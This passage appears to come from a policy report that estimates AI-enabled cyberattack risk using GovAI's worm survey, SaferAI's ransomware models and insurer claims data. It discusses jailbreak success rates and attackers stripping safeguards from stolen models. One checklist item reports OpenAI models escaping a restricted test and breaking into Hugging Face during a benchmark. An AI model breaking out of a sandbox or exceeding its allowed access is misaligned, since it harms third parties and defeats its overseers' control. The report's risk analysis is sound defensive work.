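All respondents agree that some lone hackers would release a worm if they could, because there are many lone hackers and they released worms repeatedly before 2005. The respondents disagree about organised groups and states. Halstead and Righetti put OC3 willingness at only 4% because criminal gangs avoid attacks that attract too much police attention. The gang behind Conficker, a 2008 worm that infected about 10 million computers, never used it for a major attack because it wanted to avoid that attention. OC3 also includes some terrorist groups, which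 might not be deterred, but none has launched a major worm.

The estimate for OC5 states relies mainly on history. One attack in 26 years, NotPetya, suggests about 4% a year. States that launch such attacks risk retaliation and damage to their own companies, as happened when NotPetya spread to Russian firms. The median expert estimate of 35% is much higher, but it comes from only four people.

The three groups agree more closely on capability, partly because the researchers changed several of their own uncertain estimates to roughly match the survey.

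#### Damage per attack

The researchers estimated damage themselves because it depends more on economics than on hacking. For NotPetya, they rely mainly on a study by Crosignani and colleagues (2023), which adds the $1.8 billion that eight firms reported losing to an estimated $7.3 billion drop in profits among their customers. A rougher calculation from a Ukrainian minister's figures gives only $2.6 billion.

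Both 2017 worms could have done much more damage. A security researcher stopped most of WannaCry's damage after seven hours by triggering a kill switch in its code, and Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine. If WannaCry had kept doubling at its early rate and damage had grown in proportion, it would have cost $66 billion after another six hours and $3.9 trillion after another 13. Halstead and Righetti consider the highest figures unrealistic because defenders would have taken computers offline, and because a company that has already shut down loses little more when the rest of its machines fail. They give more weight to scenarios from the insurer Lloyd's, which range from $85 billion to $193 billion, and use $150 billion as a rough upper bound.

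The chapter on damage sets the lower bound at $10 billion, but the component calculation uses $1 billion. Using the smaller figure reduces the midpoint of the range, on a logarithmic scale, from about $39 billion to about $12 billion.

### Working the calculation

For each class, the yearly chance of an attack, p, is the product of the three percentages in its row. The formula then combines the five classes:

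**chance of an attack = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)**

**expected damage from the first attack = chance of an attack × damage per attack**

Each bracket is the chance that a class doesn't attack, so their product is the chance that none does. Adding up the five chances of attack instead would double-count years in which more than one class attacks.

With the researchers' own medians, OC4 contributes 33% × 100% × 4% = 1.3% and OC5 contributes 95% × 100% × 3% = 2.9%. The other classes together add about 0.1 percentage points. The combined chance is 4.2% a year, so at $12 billion per attack, the expected damage is about $0.5 billion a year.

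| | Chance of an attack per year | Expected damage at $12 billion per attack |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI researchers | 4% | $0.5 billion |
| Experts | 38% | $4.7 billion |
| Superforecasters | 26% | $3.1 billion |

These figures multiply the medians. Halstead and Righetti ran a Monte Carlo simulation over the full ranges, so their results differ somewhat.

They describe the three groups as broadly agreeing on the size of the risk, usually to within a factor of ten, which is only just true here. Most of the gap between the researchers and the experts comes from their different estimates of how willing OC5 states are. If the experts put this at 5%, as the superforecasters do, instead of 35%, their estimated chance of an attack would fall from 38% to about 13%.

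Past attacks give some reason to prefer the lower figure. Two attacks since 2009 imply a rate of about 13% a year. If the rate had been 38% throughout, the chance of two or fewer attacks would have been only about 2%. The experts may believe the risk has risen since 2009, but they would need a good reason to think it has risen that much.

### What AI adds

The researchers and respondents re-estimated the components, assuming AI had reached the capability threshold. In the simulation, the expected damage from the first attack rose by roughly $1–10 billion a year, with wide ranges around the medians.

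This increase would have to come from classes that are willing to attack but not yet fully capable, because AI can't make an already capable class much more capable, and an unwilling class wouldn't use the help. The table shows the most that AI could add to each class's yearly chance of attacking, in percentage points, if it made every member fully capable and left willingness unchanged.

| | GovAI researchers | Experts | Superforecasters |
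|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 99 | 90 | 99 |
| OC2 | 85 | 85 | 99 |
| OC3 | 4 | 60 | 79 |
| OC4 | 3 | 49 | 6 |
| OC5 | Under 1 | 3 | Under 1 |

In the researchers' estimates, almost all the added risk has to come from lone hackers. The experts and superforecasters also see a lot of room for more attacks by skilled groups, and the experts see the same for states like North Korea. The largest disagreement about the baseline was over how willing the most capable states are to attack, but this hardly affects the added risk, because those states can already build such worms.

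It is harder to estimate how much of this possible increase AI would cause. Meeting the bar means that one OC2 hacker in four can develop an elite exploit. If 8% of OC2 hackers can do the rest of the work and the two skills are unrelated, 2% can build a complete worm. Multiplying this by the 85% willingness gives a 1.7% chance of an attack, which at $12 billion per attack would add only about $0.2 billion a year. To add $1 billion a year, AI would have to raise the yearly chance of an attack by about eight percentage points.

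But that multiplication treats the whole class as if it contained one willing hacker. With ten, the chance that at least one can build the worm is 18%, and with 100 it is 87%. The model also assumes, for simplicity, that everyone in a class is equally able, which doesn't fit a threshold that only a quarter of the class has to meet. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate input for the number of actors might have been better. It would have helped a lot here, since the size of the OC2 class is one of the main reasons to worry about that class.

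The researchers think an AI that can write elite exploits would probably also be good at writing worms, since both depend on general coding ability. AI might also increase the damage per attack by preventing mistakes like those in WannaCry, but the risk model uses the same damage range with and without AI.

### Asking for the total directly

First-wave respondents also estimated the overall risk directly, without breaking it into components. In each cell below, the first figure is the median baseline and the second is the median if AI meets the bar.

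| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 | About 12% → 41% | About 5% → 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms in 2026 | $15 billion → $67 billion | $10 billion → $33 billion |

The chance of a $10 billion attack roughly triples, and total expected damage rises two- to fivefold. These multiples are similar, but the dollar amounts differ. Halstead and Righetti use the baseline chances in the first row to calculate expected damage from the first attack, which comes to $2.4 billion for the experts and $1 billion for the superforecasters. The experts' own estimate of total damage was about six times as high as their figure for the first attack, and the superforecasters' was about ten times as high.

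Smaller and repeat attacks could explain part of the gap, because the second question covers all worms in the year. But a few enormous attacks should account for most worm damage, so the researchers find the higher baselines implausible. Past losses average only about $1 billion a year.

Very small probabilities explain much of the difference. Respondents gave a probability for each band of damage, and the median superforecaster put the chance of losses between $1 trillion and $10 trillion at 0.1%. That band adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the expected damage. By contrast, a 35% chance of losses between $100 million and $1 billion adds at most $350 million. Few people can reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance, but choosing one over the other here could change the expected damage by billions of dollars.

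The component model avoids this problem by keeping damage to about $150 billion, but its inputs imply a higher chance of a very costly attack than respondents gave when asked directly. If damage follows a log-normal curve with 90% of its weight between $1 billion and $150 billion, a little over half of attacks would cost at least $10 billion. The experts' 38% chance of any major attack then implies about a 21% chance of one that costly, compared with their direct estimate of 12%. For the superforecasters, the implied chance is 14% and the direct estimate is 5%. The experts' answers may differ partly because fewer of them took part in the second wave, but 13 superforecasters answered both times.

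The similar multiples are the most useful result, because many errors in the baseline cancel out in a ratio. But they aren't independent confirmation, because the same people gave both sets of direct estimates after reading the same briefing, which presented elite exploits as a bottleneck.

The direct estimates can also include AI's benefits to defenders, which the component formula leaves out. Halstead and Righetti expect AI to increase the risk at first, because it speeds up finding and fixing flaws more than it speeds up installing the fixes. They are unsure whether attackers or defenders will gain more in the longer term.

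### Safeguards and early access for defenders

The survey compared open release without safeguards with two other policies, assuming that AI had met the bar:

- **Safeguards:** the developer keeps the model on its own servers, trains it to refuse requests for exploits, and protects it against jailbreaks.
- **Early access:** the public version has those safeguards for four months, while Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted groups of security testers use an unrestricted one. The developer then releases the model openly.

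The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought either policy would make a $10 billion attack less likely than open release would. Respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected only a small effect. A policy would have to cut the risk by about 71% on the experts' figures, or 67% on the superforecasters', to cancel out AI's contribution.

Respondents thought safeguards would mostly stop OC1 and OC2 attackers. These attackers matter most in the researchers' risk model, so safeguards should work well. Safeguards would help less if groups and states matter more than the risk model assumes, as the experts think, because those attackers could get round them. Several respondents worried that a sophisticated group would steal the AI model, remove its safeguards and sell exploits to others, which would give lone hackers the help anyway.

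Many doubted that four months was long enough for defenders, who have a huge amount of software to check. Some pointed out that attackers would eventually get the full model. But a head start could have lasting value if defenders use it to fix flaws that the model would otherwise have helped attackers find. The survey can't show how many of these flaws they would fix.

### How the forecasts aged

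First-wave respondents also predicted when AI would meet the bar. The report's summary gives median forecasts of 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters, but a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti now say these forecasts appear conservative.

At the time of the survey, AI was good at finding software flaws but poor at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6 turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, did so 181 times. It also produced an exploit for the FreeBSD operating system that has three of the four elite features but doesn't reach 10 million systems. Anthropic's experts used a lot of computing power to get these results, so the results don't show what a lone hacker could do in three months.

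Halstead and Righetti don't think AI has met the bar, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards is publicly available. They can't rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would meet it. They are confusing what a model can do with who can access it. A developer could test whether an unrestricted version meets the bar by giving it to hackers in a controlled study before deciding how to release the model.

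### Compared with SaferAI's models

The GovAI model has a clear advantage for rare disasters because it estimates the chance that an attack happens at all in a given year, while SaferAI's simulations describe uncertainty about long-run averages. The survey's damage bands also come close to the loss curve that Kaplan and Garrick called for.

But the headline results are medians, which may not reflect much of the tail. With the log-normal curve used above, the median damage per attack is $12 billion but the mean is about $39 billion. Using the mean would roughly triple the dollar figures in the worked example. The component model also counts only the first attack each year, because that attack might lead to either better defences or copycats. If copycats are common, the model misses some of the worst years.

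The GovAI model is easier to check than SaferAI's small-firm ransomware model. It has 15 capability and willingness inputs and one damage range, so a reader can change a disputed number and recalculate the baseline by hand. The SaferAI model needed estimates for ten factors at five levels of AI ability, but that detail lets a defender see which stage of an attack AI makes easier. The GovAI model mostly shows whether one particular obstacle matters.

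The GovAI survey was also fairly cheap. At $700 each, the 21 first-wave respondents would have cost about $15,000, not counting the researchers' time. SaferAI's nine experts could each spend up to a month of part-time work on a single scenario, but SaferAI got estimates for several levels of AI ability. The GovAI survey covers only a world without further AI progress and one in which AI meets the bar, so it gives no estimate for a model that helps 5% of lone hackers, or 80%.

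## Checking a model against defence, economics and observed losses

A risk model with accurate inputs can still give a badly wrong total if it leaves out something important. SaferAI's models leave out how defenders respond to AI, how hard it is for criminals to get unrestricted use of it, and whether higher profits lead to more attacks. A reviewer can judge how much each omission matters by adding a simple version of the missing term to the small-firm ransomware example. In that example, multiplying the most likely values gives annual damage of $104 million in the baseline, $258 million in the 2025 state-of-the-art setting and $590 million in the saturated setting.

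### Defenders who adapt

Murray and colleagues hold defences constant while attackers' AI improves, because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. They say the models could easily include defenders' responses later. But the same AI abilities help defenders find flaws, detect threats and respond to incidents faster, as Yong points out in *When machines attack* (2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements.

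Small improvements in defence could cancel AI's effect because they compound over the nine stages of an attack. If better defences cut the attackers' success rate by about 18% at every stage (from 60% to 49%, say), damage in the saturated setting would fall from $590 million back to the baseline. In the 2025 setting, a cut of about 10% per stage would be enough. A firm that improved its defences at only one stage would have to cut the success rate there by 82% to return to the baseline in the saturated setting.

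Adoption will also be uneven. Suppose 40% of firms buy tools that halve attackers' success rate. The average success rate falls by 20% if gangs pick their victims at random, but it doesn't fall at all if they can tell which firms have the tools and attack the others instead. SaferAI's researchers expect small infrastructure operators to adopt AI more slowly than attackers, so those operators could face more attacks even while the average firm gets safer.

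Defence also costs money. A tool that prevents $50 million of damage and costs $40 million leaves society only $10 million better off. SaferAI's totals include damage but not spending on defence, so they leave out any harm from firms having to spend more on security.

### Attackers who can't get the AI

Murray and colleagues note that perfectly robust safeguards would eliminate the harm from a given AI model, and the access multiplier they suggest for later versions could capture this. It should apply only to the damage AI adds, because criminals without the AI can still attack in the old way:

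**expected damage = baseline + access × (damage with AI − baseline)**

With 10% access in the saturated setting, expected damage is $104 million + 0.1 × $486 million, or about $153 million. Multiplying the whole $590 million by 10% would give $59 million, which is less than the $104 million expected without AI.

Even the correct formula probably overstates how much damage the safeguards prevent, because criminals who can't use the best AI may use a weaker one, such as a modified open-weight model. If the weaker one matches the 2025 setting, expected damage at 10% access is 0.1 × $590 million + 0.9 × $258 million, or about $291 million. The safeguards then prevent $299 million of damage instead of $437 million.

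Estimating access is hard, and refusal rates are a poor substitute. If each attempt to jailbreak Astra had the 8.5% chance of working that OpenAI's tests imply, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and a full attack may need many answers from the AI, so actual access could be well above or below either figure. If a few gangs carry out most attacks and are also best at getting round safeguards, the share of attacks that use the AI could be much larger than the share of gangs that have it, so the access figure should be the share of attacks.

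### Attackers who respond to profit

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a higher success rate might attract more attackers, but their models don't include this effect. Fabien, the commenter who questioned SaferAI's method on LessWrong, thought it could matter a lot, because a type of attack might become much more common once it is very profitable.

In the ransomware baseline, a gang collects an average of about $10,600 per attempt (6.4% × $165,000). In the 2025 setting, an attempt has an 11% chance of success, a successful attack has a 33.7% chance of leading to a payment, and the average payment is $627,000. That comes to about $23,200 per attempt, or 2.2 times as much. Yet the simulated experts' estimates imply only 29% more attempts, up from 2,000 a year to 2,580. If attempts had risen in proportion to revenue per attempt, there would be about 4,400 a year, and annual damage would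 be $443 million instead of $258 million.

This is probably too simple. Gangs would run out of easy targets, firms that lose money would improve their defences, and police would pay more attention. The simulated experts may also have allowed for higher profits when they estimated the number of gangs, in which case a separate profit term would count the effect twice. But SaferAI collects its estimates of attack success and attack numbers separately, so it has no way to check that they are consistent.

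AI can also raise profits by making attacks cheaper. Suppose an attempt costs a gang $10,000 and succeeds 5% of the time. To break even, the gang must make $200,000 from each successful attack. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $500, the gang needs only $10,000 per success, and many smaller firms become worth attacking. William Altman of the cyber risk company CyberCube makes this argument in Snape (2026), *Agentic AI attacks could drive higher cyber claim frequency, experts warn*. He was discussing JADEPUFFER, a campaign in which a human chose the target and an AI agent handled the break-in and the extortion. A model that covers only firms with revenue of $10–50 million would miss new attacks on smaller ones.

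Crime-as-a-service, in which specialists sell hacking tools and services to other criminals, is a precedent for this kind of expansion. *Tracking the unseen* (Doyle and Moschetta, 2026) says this trade opened cybercrime to organised criminals with little technical skill and increased both the number of criminals and the volume of attacks. The paper also says that cybercriminals used to avoid attacks that could directly kill people, but now commonly disrupt services such as hospitals. That is some reason to doubt the simulated experts' argument that fear of the police would keep gangs from attacking more often.

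### Many small estimates or one large one

These feedbacks are a large part of Fabien's case for asking experts to estimate annual damage directly. Fabien called them "crucial considerations", meaning that each could change the total massively. Other examples were government intervention if losses became very large, new kinds of attack, and the flaws that defenders find in their own software. Fabien still wanted experts to explain their reasoning and saw narrow estimates as useful inputs to a broader judgement, but didn't think multiplying them would produce a good total.

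A SaferAI researcher agreed that the models' biggest drawback is probably that they are static. The researcher doubted that direct questions would fix this, since experts would have to work out all the feedbacks in their heads. Narrower questions are easier to answer, but the researcher wasn't sure that this advantage remains once the answers are combined, because errors may compound.

How badly the errors compound depends on whether they are related. The ransomware model multiplies 12 main inputs, which are the nine stages, the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage per success. Suppose each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 1.2.

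| Relationship between the 12 errors | Typical error in the total |
|---|---|
| Independent | Factor of 1.9 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | Factor of 5.0 |
| All the same size and in the same direction | Factor of 8.9 |

Independent errors partly cancel, so the total is off by a factor of about 1.2^√12. If every estimate is too high by a factor of 1.2, the total is too high by a factor of 1.2^12. An expert who estimates the total directly and is typically wrong by a factor of three would therefore be less accurate than the 12 combined inputs if the input errors are independent, but more accurate if those errors have a correlation of 0.5.

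The errors in SaferAI's estimates are probably somewhat correlated, because its experts share a baseline and an expert who overrates AI will tend to do so at every stage. Direct estimates can also be wrong. In Halstead and Righetti's worm survey, for example, respondents' baseline estimates of total damage were at least ten times the average past loss.

SaferAI hopes to collect both kinds of estimate, which would help show where its breakdown is unrealistic. For example, if the stages imply $590 million and the same experts put the total at $250 million, the organisers could ask them to explain the difference. An answer such as "firms would patch faster" would identify a term missing from the model. Collecting both would take more time and money, and SaferAI's study of a single scenario already took eight weeks and $10,000.

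### Global losses and the problem of detecting AI

Observed losses could in principle settle some of these arguments. SaferAI's researchers say they haven't yet compared their models with real incident data, and have invited people who have such data to work with them.

The obvious place to look for AI's effect is the total cost of cybercrime, but estimates of it run from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates, 20 of which they had calculated themselves from other organisations' data. They then built their own from three sources:

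| Cost | Source | Estimate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals' direct losses | US academic survey of victims, scaled to the world | $200 billion |
| Businesses' direct losses and response costs | British government survey, scaled to the world | $200 billion |
| Additional defence spending | Global cybersecurity spending | $100 billion |
| **Total** | | **$500 billion** |

The estimate's 90% interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, although the report's outline gives a narrower range of $200–550 billion. The estimate includes online fraud as well as hacking, but excludes costs that are hard to measure, such as stolen intellectual property and lost business.

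They also show that a simpler method, scaling up reported losses, is very sensitive to the assumed reporting rate. Victims reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024. Assuming the world's losses are 3.8 times those of the US, in line with GDP, the global total is $631 billion if 10% of cybercrime gets reported, but about $70 billion if 90% does.

If AI raised the annual cost of cybercrime by 20%, from $500 billion to $600 billion, the new total would still be well inside the 90% interval. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that gradual increases from AI aren't directly detectable. They are probably right, but the wide interval alone doesn't show it, because researchers can detect a trend without knowing the true level if they make the same error every year. For example, if victims always report 10% of crimes, a 20% rise in crime still produces a 20% rise in reports.

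The bigger problem is that the errors change over time. If the share of crimes that victims report rises from 10% to 12%, reports go up by 20% even if the amount of crime stays the same. Changes in legal definitions or survey questions can have similar effects. Even a real increase in crime wouldn't show that AI caused it. The total could also stay flat because AI was helping attackers and defenders about equally.

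A narrow scenario would make a better test. SaferAI's ransomware baseline has 128 successful attacks a year, and its estimates for the 2025 setting imply about 284. Random variation from year to year would be only about 9%, so anyone counting these particular attacks would easily notice the increase. But published data rarely separates attacks by the size of the firm, how the attackers got in and what they did afterwards.

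A reviewer also has to check that the data and the model count the same costs. SaferAI's recovery cost includes lost business, which Lukosiute and colleagues leave out. FBI totals mostly cover money that went to the criminals. *Business email fraud drives bulk of US cybercrime losses* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that business email compromise, in which criminals use a hacked or faked email account to divert payments, caused more than seven times the combined losses from ransomware, data breaches and intellectual property theft in 2025. In SaferAI's ransomware baseline, recovery makes up about four-fifths of the damage. If the FBI figures for those three crimes leave out a similar share, including recovery costs would reduce the ratio from seven to about 1.4. The FBI can also freeze or recover roughly 70% of the money in certain domestic email cases, so some of the reported losses aren't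 permanent.

Ransom payments are easier to track, but they leave out recovery costs. Coveware's average payment recently rose fivefold, and swings that large could easily hide a doubling caused by AI.

### What insurers have seen

Insurance claims usually include recovery costs, and insurers can calculate how often their customers get attacked because they know how many they have. The insurer Coalition recorded claims from 1.54% of its policyholders in 2025, up 3% on the year before, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). The average claim fell by 19% to $116,000, so the average cost per policyholder fell by about 17%, to roughly $1,790. Coalition had about 100,000 policyholders and so about 1,540 claims, few enough that the 3% rise could easily be chance.

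Coalition credits the lower costs to better security practices and faster responses, which SaferAI's models hold constant. SaferAI estimates that the AI of 2025 could raise small-firm ransomware damage to 2.5 times the baseline. That estimate would have been badly wrong as a forecast of overall insured losses in 2025, but Coalition's figures don't refute it, because it covers one type of attack and assumes that all the attackers make full use of AI.

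Insurance claims can also be used to check individual inputs. Coalition reports that initial ransom demands rose by 47% to an average of over $1 million, but that only 14% of victims paid. SaferAI assumes that 30% pay in the baseline and that AI raises this share slightly. Coalition also found that 70% of ransomware cases involved both data theft and encryption, compared with SaferAI's 40%. Using 14% and 70% in SaferAI's baseline would lower the expected ransom from $165,000 to $77,000 and raise the number of gangs from 10 to 16. Annual damage would rise from $104 million to about $149 million. Coalition's customers may not be typical, since they have an insurer to advise them, and some of the attackers in 2025 were probably already using AI.

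#### Email fraud as a partial success

The strongest sign of AI's effect in Coalition's data is in email fraud. Coalition's *Risk Intelligence Briefing* uses claims from more than 110,000 policyholders to identify where AI has and hasn't led to more claims. Woods (2026), in *AI Is Changing Cybercrime*, reports that Coalition's overall claims frequency was fairly stable from 2022 to 2025, but claims for business email compromise rose by 30% in late 2025 and kept rising in 2026. Woods sees growing evidence that AI contributed, because it can now write phishing messages, steal passwords and search inboxes for valuable information. EvilTokens, an AI-enabled phishing service for criminals, appeared in February 2026.

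This fits SaferAI's finding that OC1 phishing had the largest increase of the nine scenarios in the 2025 setting. Comparing types of crime is more reliable than looking at one total, because a change in Coalition's customers or in their willingness to report would probably affect other claims too. The match is only modest evidence for the model, because Coalition's category isn't the same as SaferAI's scenario and people could already see that AI was good at writing emails when SaferAI collected its estimates.

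Woods' explanation also counts somewhat against another SaferAI result, that attempts per actor is never the largest contributor to the increase. Woods thinks the main effect is that automation lets criminals launch attacks on a scale that used to be too difficult or expensive. However, a service like EvilTokens could also bring in new criminals, and claims data can't distinguish their attacks from those of existing criminals who are attacking more often.

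#### The rise in autumn 2026

In July 2026, Altman called AI-run attacks "an early signal to weigh in pricing, not yet a trend of losses". By November, several reports suggested that a trend had begun. Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026) reports that clients of the insurance broker Marsh had 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May. *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Drive Claims Surge at Japan Insurers* (Sano, 2026) describes a sharp jump in claims at Japan's biggest property insurers.

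Marsh's increase is too large to be due to chance if the incidents are independent. But a single flaw in popular software could have affected many clients at once, and two fortnights of data can't show whether October is always busier than May. Meredith Schnur, who leads Marsh's cyber practice in the US and Canada, said AI could account for "a significant number" of the incidents because there are signs that attackers use AI tools to find weaknesses, though this is her informed judgement rather than a count. She also said organisations were taking longer to contain attacks.

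Longer delays may also link the number of attacks to the damage each one does. *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Satter, 2026) reports that the Israeli security company Sygnia reached capacity in late October. If victims have to wait for help, each successful attack will probably cost more. SaferAI's models treat the number of attacks and the damage per attack as independent, so they would underestimate total damage in a surge.

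#### Why claims rarely mention AI

Insurers mostly don't record whether an attacker used AI. The insurer Chubb describes AI as multiplying existing risks rather than creating new categories of claims. If so, AI-assisted ransomware appears in the records as ransomware. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, yet it isn't among the top 20 causes in the insurer Allianz's claims data. Allianz thinks the confirmed cases are only a small part of the total. But its definition of AI losses covers more than attacks, including liability claims against companies and their directors, so better labels wouldn't necessarily give a count of AI-enabled attacks.

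The cases that people identify are likely to be those where the use of AI is visible. Woods describes an employee who sent $190,000 to criminals after a video call with a deepfake of a chief executive. Investigators could tell that AI was involved because the employee had seen and heard the fake. They would find it much harder to spot the use of AI in a well-written email or malicious code.

Insurers also see only a small part of cybercrime. Claims Journal cites a forecast from the data company GlobalData that worldwide cyber insurance premiums will reach $16.6 billion in 2026, about 3% of the $500 billion estimate for global losses. GlobalData expects premiums to grow by 10% in 2027, so it doesn't seem to expect insured losses to multiply within a year.

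GovAI recommends tracking more direct signs of AI use, such as AI-generated code in malware, discussions of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in hiring by fraud operations. If fraud operations employed fewer people while stealing as much as before, AI would be a likely explanation. These signs could show whether criminals have adopted AI as fully as SaferAI's models assume, though they wouldn't measure the damage.

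### A checklist for reviewers

- **Access:** Does the result assume that every attacker can use the AI? Set access to zero and check that the total returns to the baseline, or to the damage expected with the next-best AI available.
- **Defence:** How much would defences have to improve to cancel the increase? If the answer is 10% per stage, the model needs a defence term before anyone uses it as a forecast.
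- **Profit:** How much does an attacker earn per attempt with and without AI? If earnings double and the number of attacks hardly changes, ask the experts why.
- **Shared errors:** Which inputs come from the same people, dataset or AI model? Change all of them in the same direction at once, not only one at a time.
- **Costs:** Do the model and the data used to test it both include recovery, lost business and defence spending?
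- **Harm without an attacker:** Could an AI cause the damage by itself? Snape reports that OpenAI models escaped a restricted test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for answers to a security benchmark. With no malicious actors, SaferAI's equation would put the expected damage at zero.
- **A prediction that can fail:** Have the modellers named a dataset, a date and a result that would count against them? A prediction that one type of attack will grow faster than another is easier to test than a dollar total.
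- **Age:** When did the modellers last update the inputs? Murray and colleagues expect that models like theirs will need constant revision, and that some will need replacing as criminals change their methods.

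## Setting a cyber risk tolerance from the estimates

A regulator that wants to cap the harm from AI-enabled cybercrime has to choose an amount and say what it covers. The coverage can matter as much as the amount. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) looks at how regulators of nuclear power, aviation, shipping and other industries make these choices. The paper calls a risk tolerance a "risk threshold".

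### What the limit covers

The simplest limit is a cap on expected annual damage, but this treats rare disasters the same as frequent smaller losses with the same average. A regulator that is more concerned about rare disasters can instead limit the probability that damage exceeds a given amount, and set lower probability limits for larger amounts. The Dutch nuclear regulator does this with deaths: an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times less likely. A cyber regulator that copied this rule and accepted a 10% yearly chance of a $1 billion attack would accept only a 0.1% yearly chance of a $10 billion attack.

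The limit can apply to the total risk or only to the risk AI adds. In GovAI's worm survey, the median expert put the chance of a $10 billion attack in 2026 at about 12% without further AI progress, and at 41% if AI met the survey's capability bar. The total risk would therefore exceed a 10% limit even without that progress. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the added risk, and to measure it in absolute terms because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

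The amount of harm AI adds depends on the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers use inconsistent baselines, including human performance. In the small-firm ransomware example, AI in the saturated setting adds $486 million a year compared with no AI, but only $332 million compared with the AI of 2025. If ten companies sell equally capable models, withdrawing one hardly changes what criminals can do. Each company could report almost no added harm, even though the ten together add $486 million. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could all behave recklessly because each expects the others to. A limit on all AI models combined would prevent this, but somebody would have to divide it between the companies.

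A limit also has to take into account the number of scenarios it covers. The US authorities once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast from a rocket launch. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same overall. Similarly, a limit of $100 million for each of SaferAI's nine scenarios would allow $900 million in total.

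#### Why GovAI would count only 6 to 12 months

Halstead and Righetti argue that developers should count the harm from misuse only over the first 6 to 12 months when they design capability thresholds. They cite an estimate that open-weight models are about six months behind the best models. Once an equally capable open model exists, criminals can remove its safeguards and switch to it, so the original developer's safeguards no longer prevent much misuse.

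Their other reason is that some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Training methods become two to six times more efficient each year, so within a year some developers could match today's regulated models while staying below the cut-off.

This is a good argument about how much one company's safeguards can achieve, but a weaker one for ignoring later harm, especially if the company's release helps others catch up. Counting only six months of added damage also halves the estimate, from $486 million a year to $243 million. A company that releases a better model every six months would always be in the first six months of some release, so a regulator would need to add the periods together.

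#### Benefits to defenders

The Frontier Model Forum says developers must weigh the benefits their models provide to defenders. If an AI adds $486 million of ransomware damage but helps firms prevent $400 million, the net harm is $86 million, which is within a $100 million limit. A regulator could instead compare the full $486 million with a higher limit that already allows for the benefits. Subtracting the benefits and also raising the limit would count them twice. Net harm can also obscure who bears the losses, since the firms that avoid attacks may not be the firms that suffer the additional attacks.

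#### Choosing the amount

Koessler and colleagues found three ways to choose a limit: looking at the risks people already accept, copying other industries, and weighing costs against benefits. Most regulators seem to copy other industries. That still leaves a wide range of possible limits, because the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

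Many industries use two limits. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Under the "as low as reasonably practicable" principle, an operator whose risk falls between two such limits must keep reducing it until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

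### Working back from $100 million

A capability threshold can come from a harm limit by running the risk model backwards. Murray and colleagues outline four steps in their methodology paper:

1. Work out how the modelled scenario relates to the wider category it represents.
2. Translate the general limit into a limit for that scenario.
3. Find how strong the safeguards must be to stay below it.
4. Measure whether the actual safeguards are that strong.

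Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator accepts $1 billion a year of added ransomware damage and assumes that SaferAI's small-firm scenario accounts for a tenth of it. The limit for that scenario is then $100 million a year.

The baseline is $104 million, so AI reaches the limit when it raises total damage to $204 million, or 1.96 times the baseline. Multiplying the simulated experts' most likely values gives 2.5 times the baseline in the 2025 state-of-the-art setting and 5.7 times in the saturated setting. AI therefore crosses the limit below the 2025 setting. SaferAI placed the best system of 2025 at task 14 on BountyBench. If the logarithm of damage rises steadily with benchmark position, AI crosses the limit about three-quarters of the way from the baseline to that task, at roughly task 10. This figure is rough because the simulated experts' estimates didn't rise steadily.

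By these estimates, the best AI of October 2025 already exceeded the limit if every gang in the scenario had unrestricted use of it, but this result depends on which percentile is used. The table subtracts the same $104 million baseline from different estimates of total damage.

| Estimate of damage with AI | Added in 2025 setting | Added in saturated setting | Where AI crosses $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
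| 5th percentile of simulation | −$95 million | −$74 million | Not within the modelled range |
| Peak of simulation | −$1 million | $92 million | Not within the modelled range |
| Most likely values multiplied | $154 million | $486 million | Below the 2025 setting |
| 95th percentile of simulation | $1.6 billion | $2.8 billion | Well below the 2025 setting |

The negative figures appear because the baseline didn't go through the same simulation, not because AI would reduce crime. Even with a simulated baseline, the total for the saturated setting would vary almost a hundredfold, from $30 million to $2.9 billion.

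The count of gangs without AI matters as much. This table keeps the uplift the same and changes only that count.

| Gangs without AI | Baseline damage | Uplift that adds $100 million | Added in 2025 setting | Added in saturated setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | 10.6 times | $15 million | $49 million |
| 10 | $104 million | 1.96 times | $154 million | $486 million |
| 40 | $417 million | 1.24 times | $617 million | $1.9 billion |

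If there is one gang, even an AI that solves every benchmark task stays within the limit, but if there are 40, an AI that raises damage by a quarter exceeds it. Both counts are within SaferAI's range.

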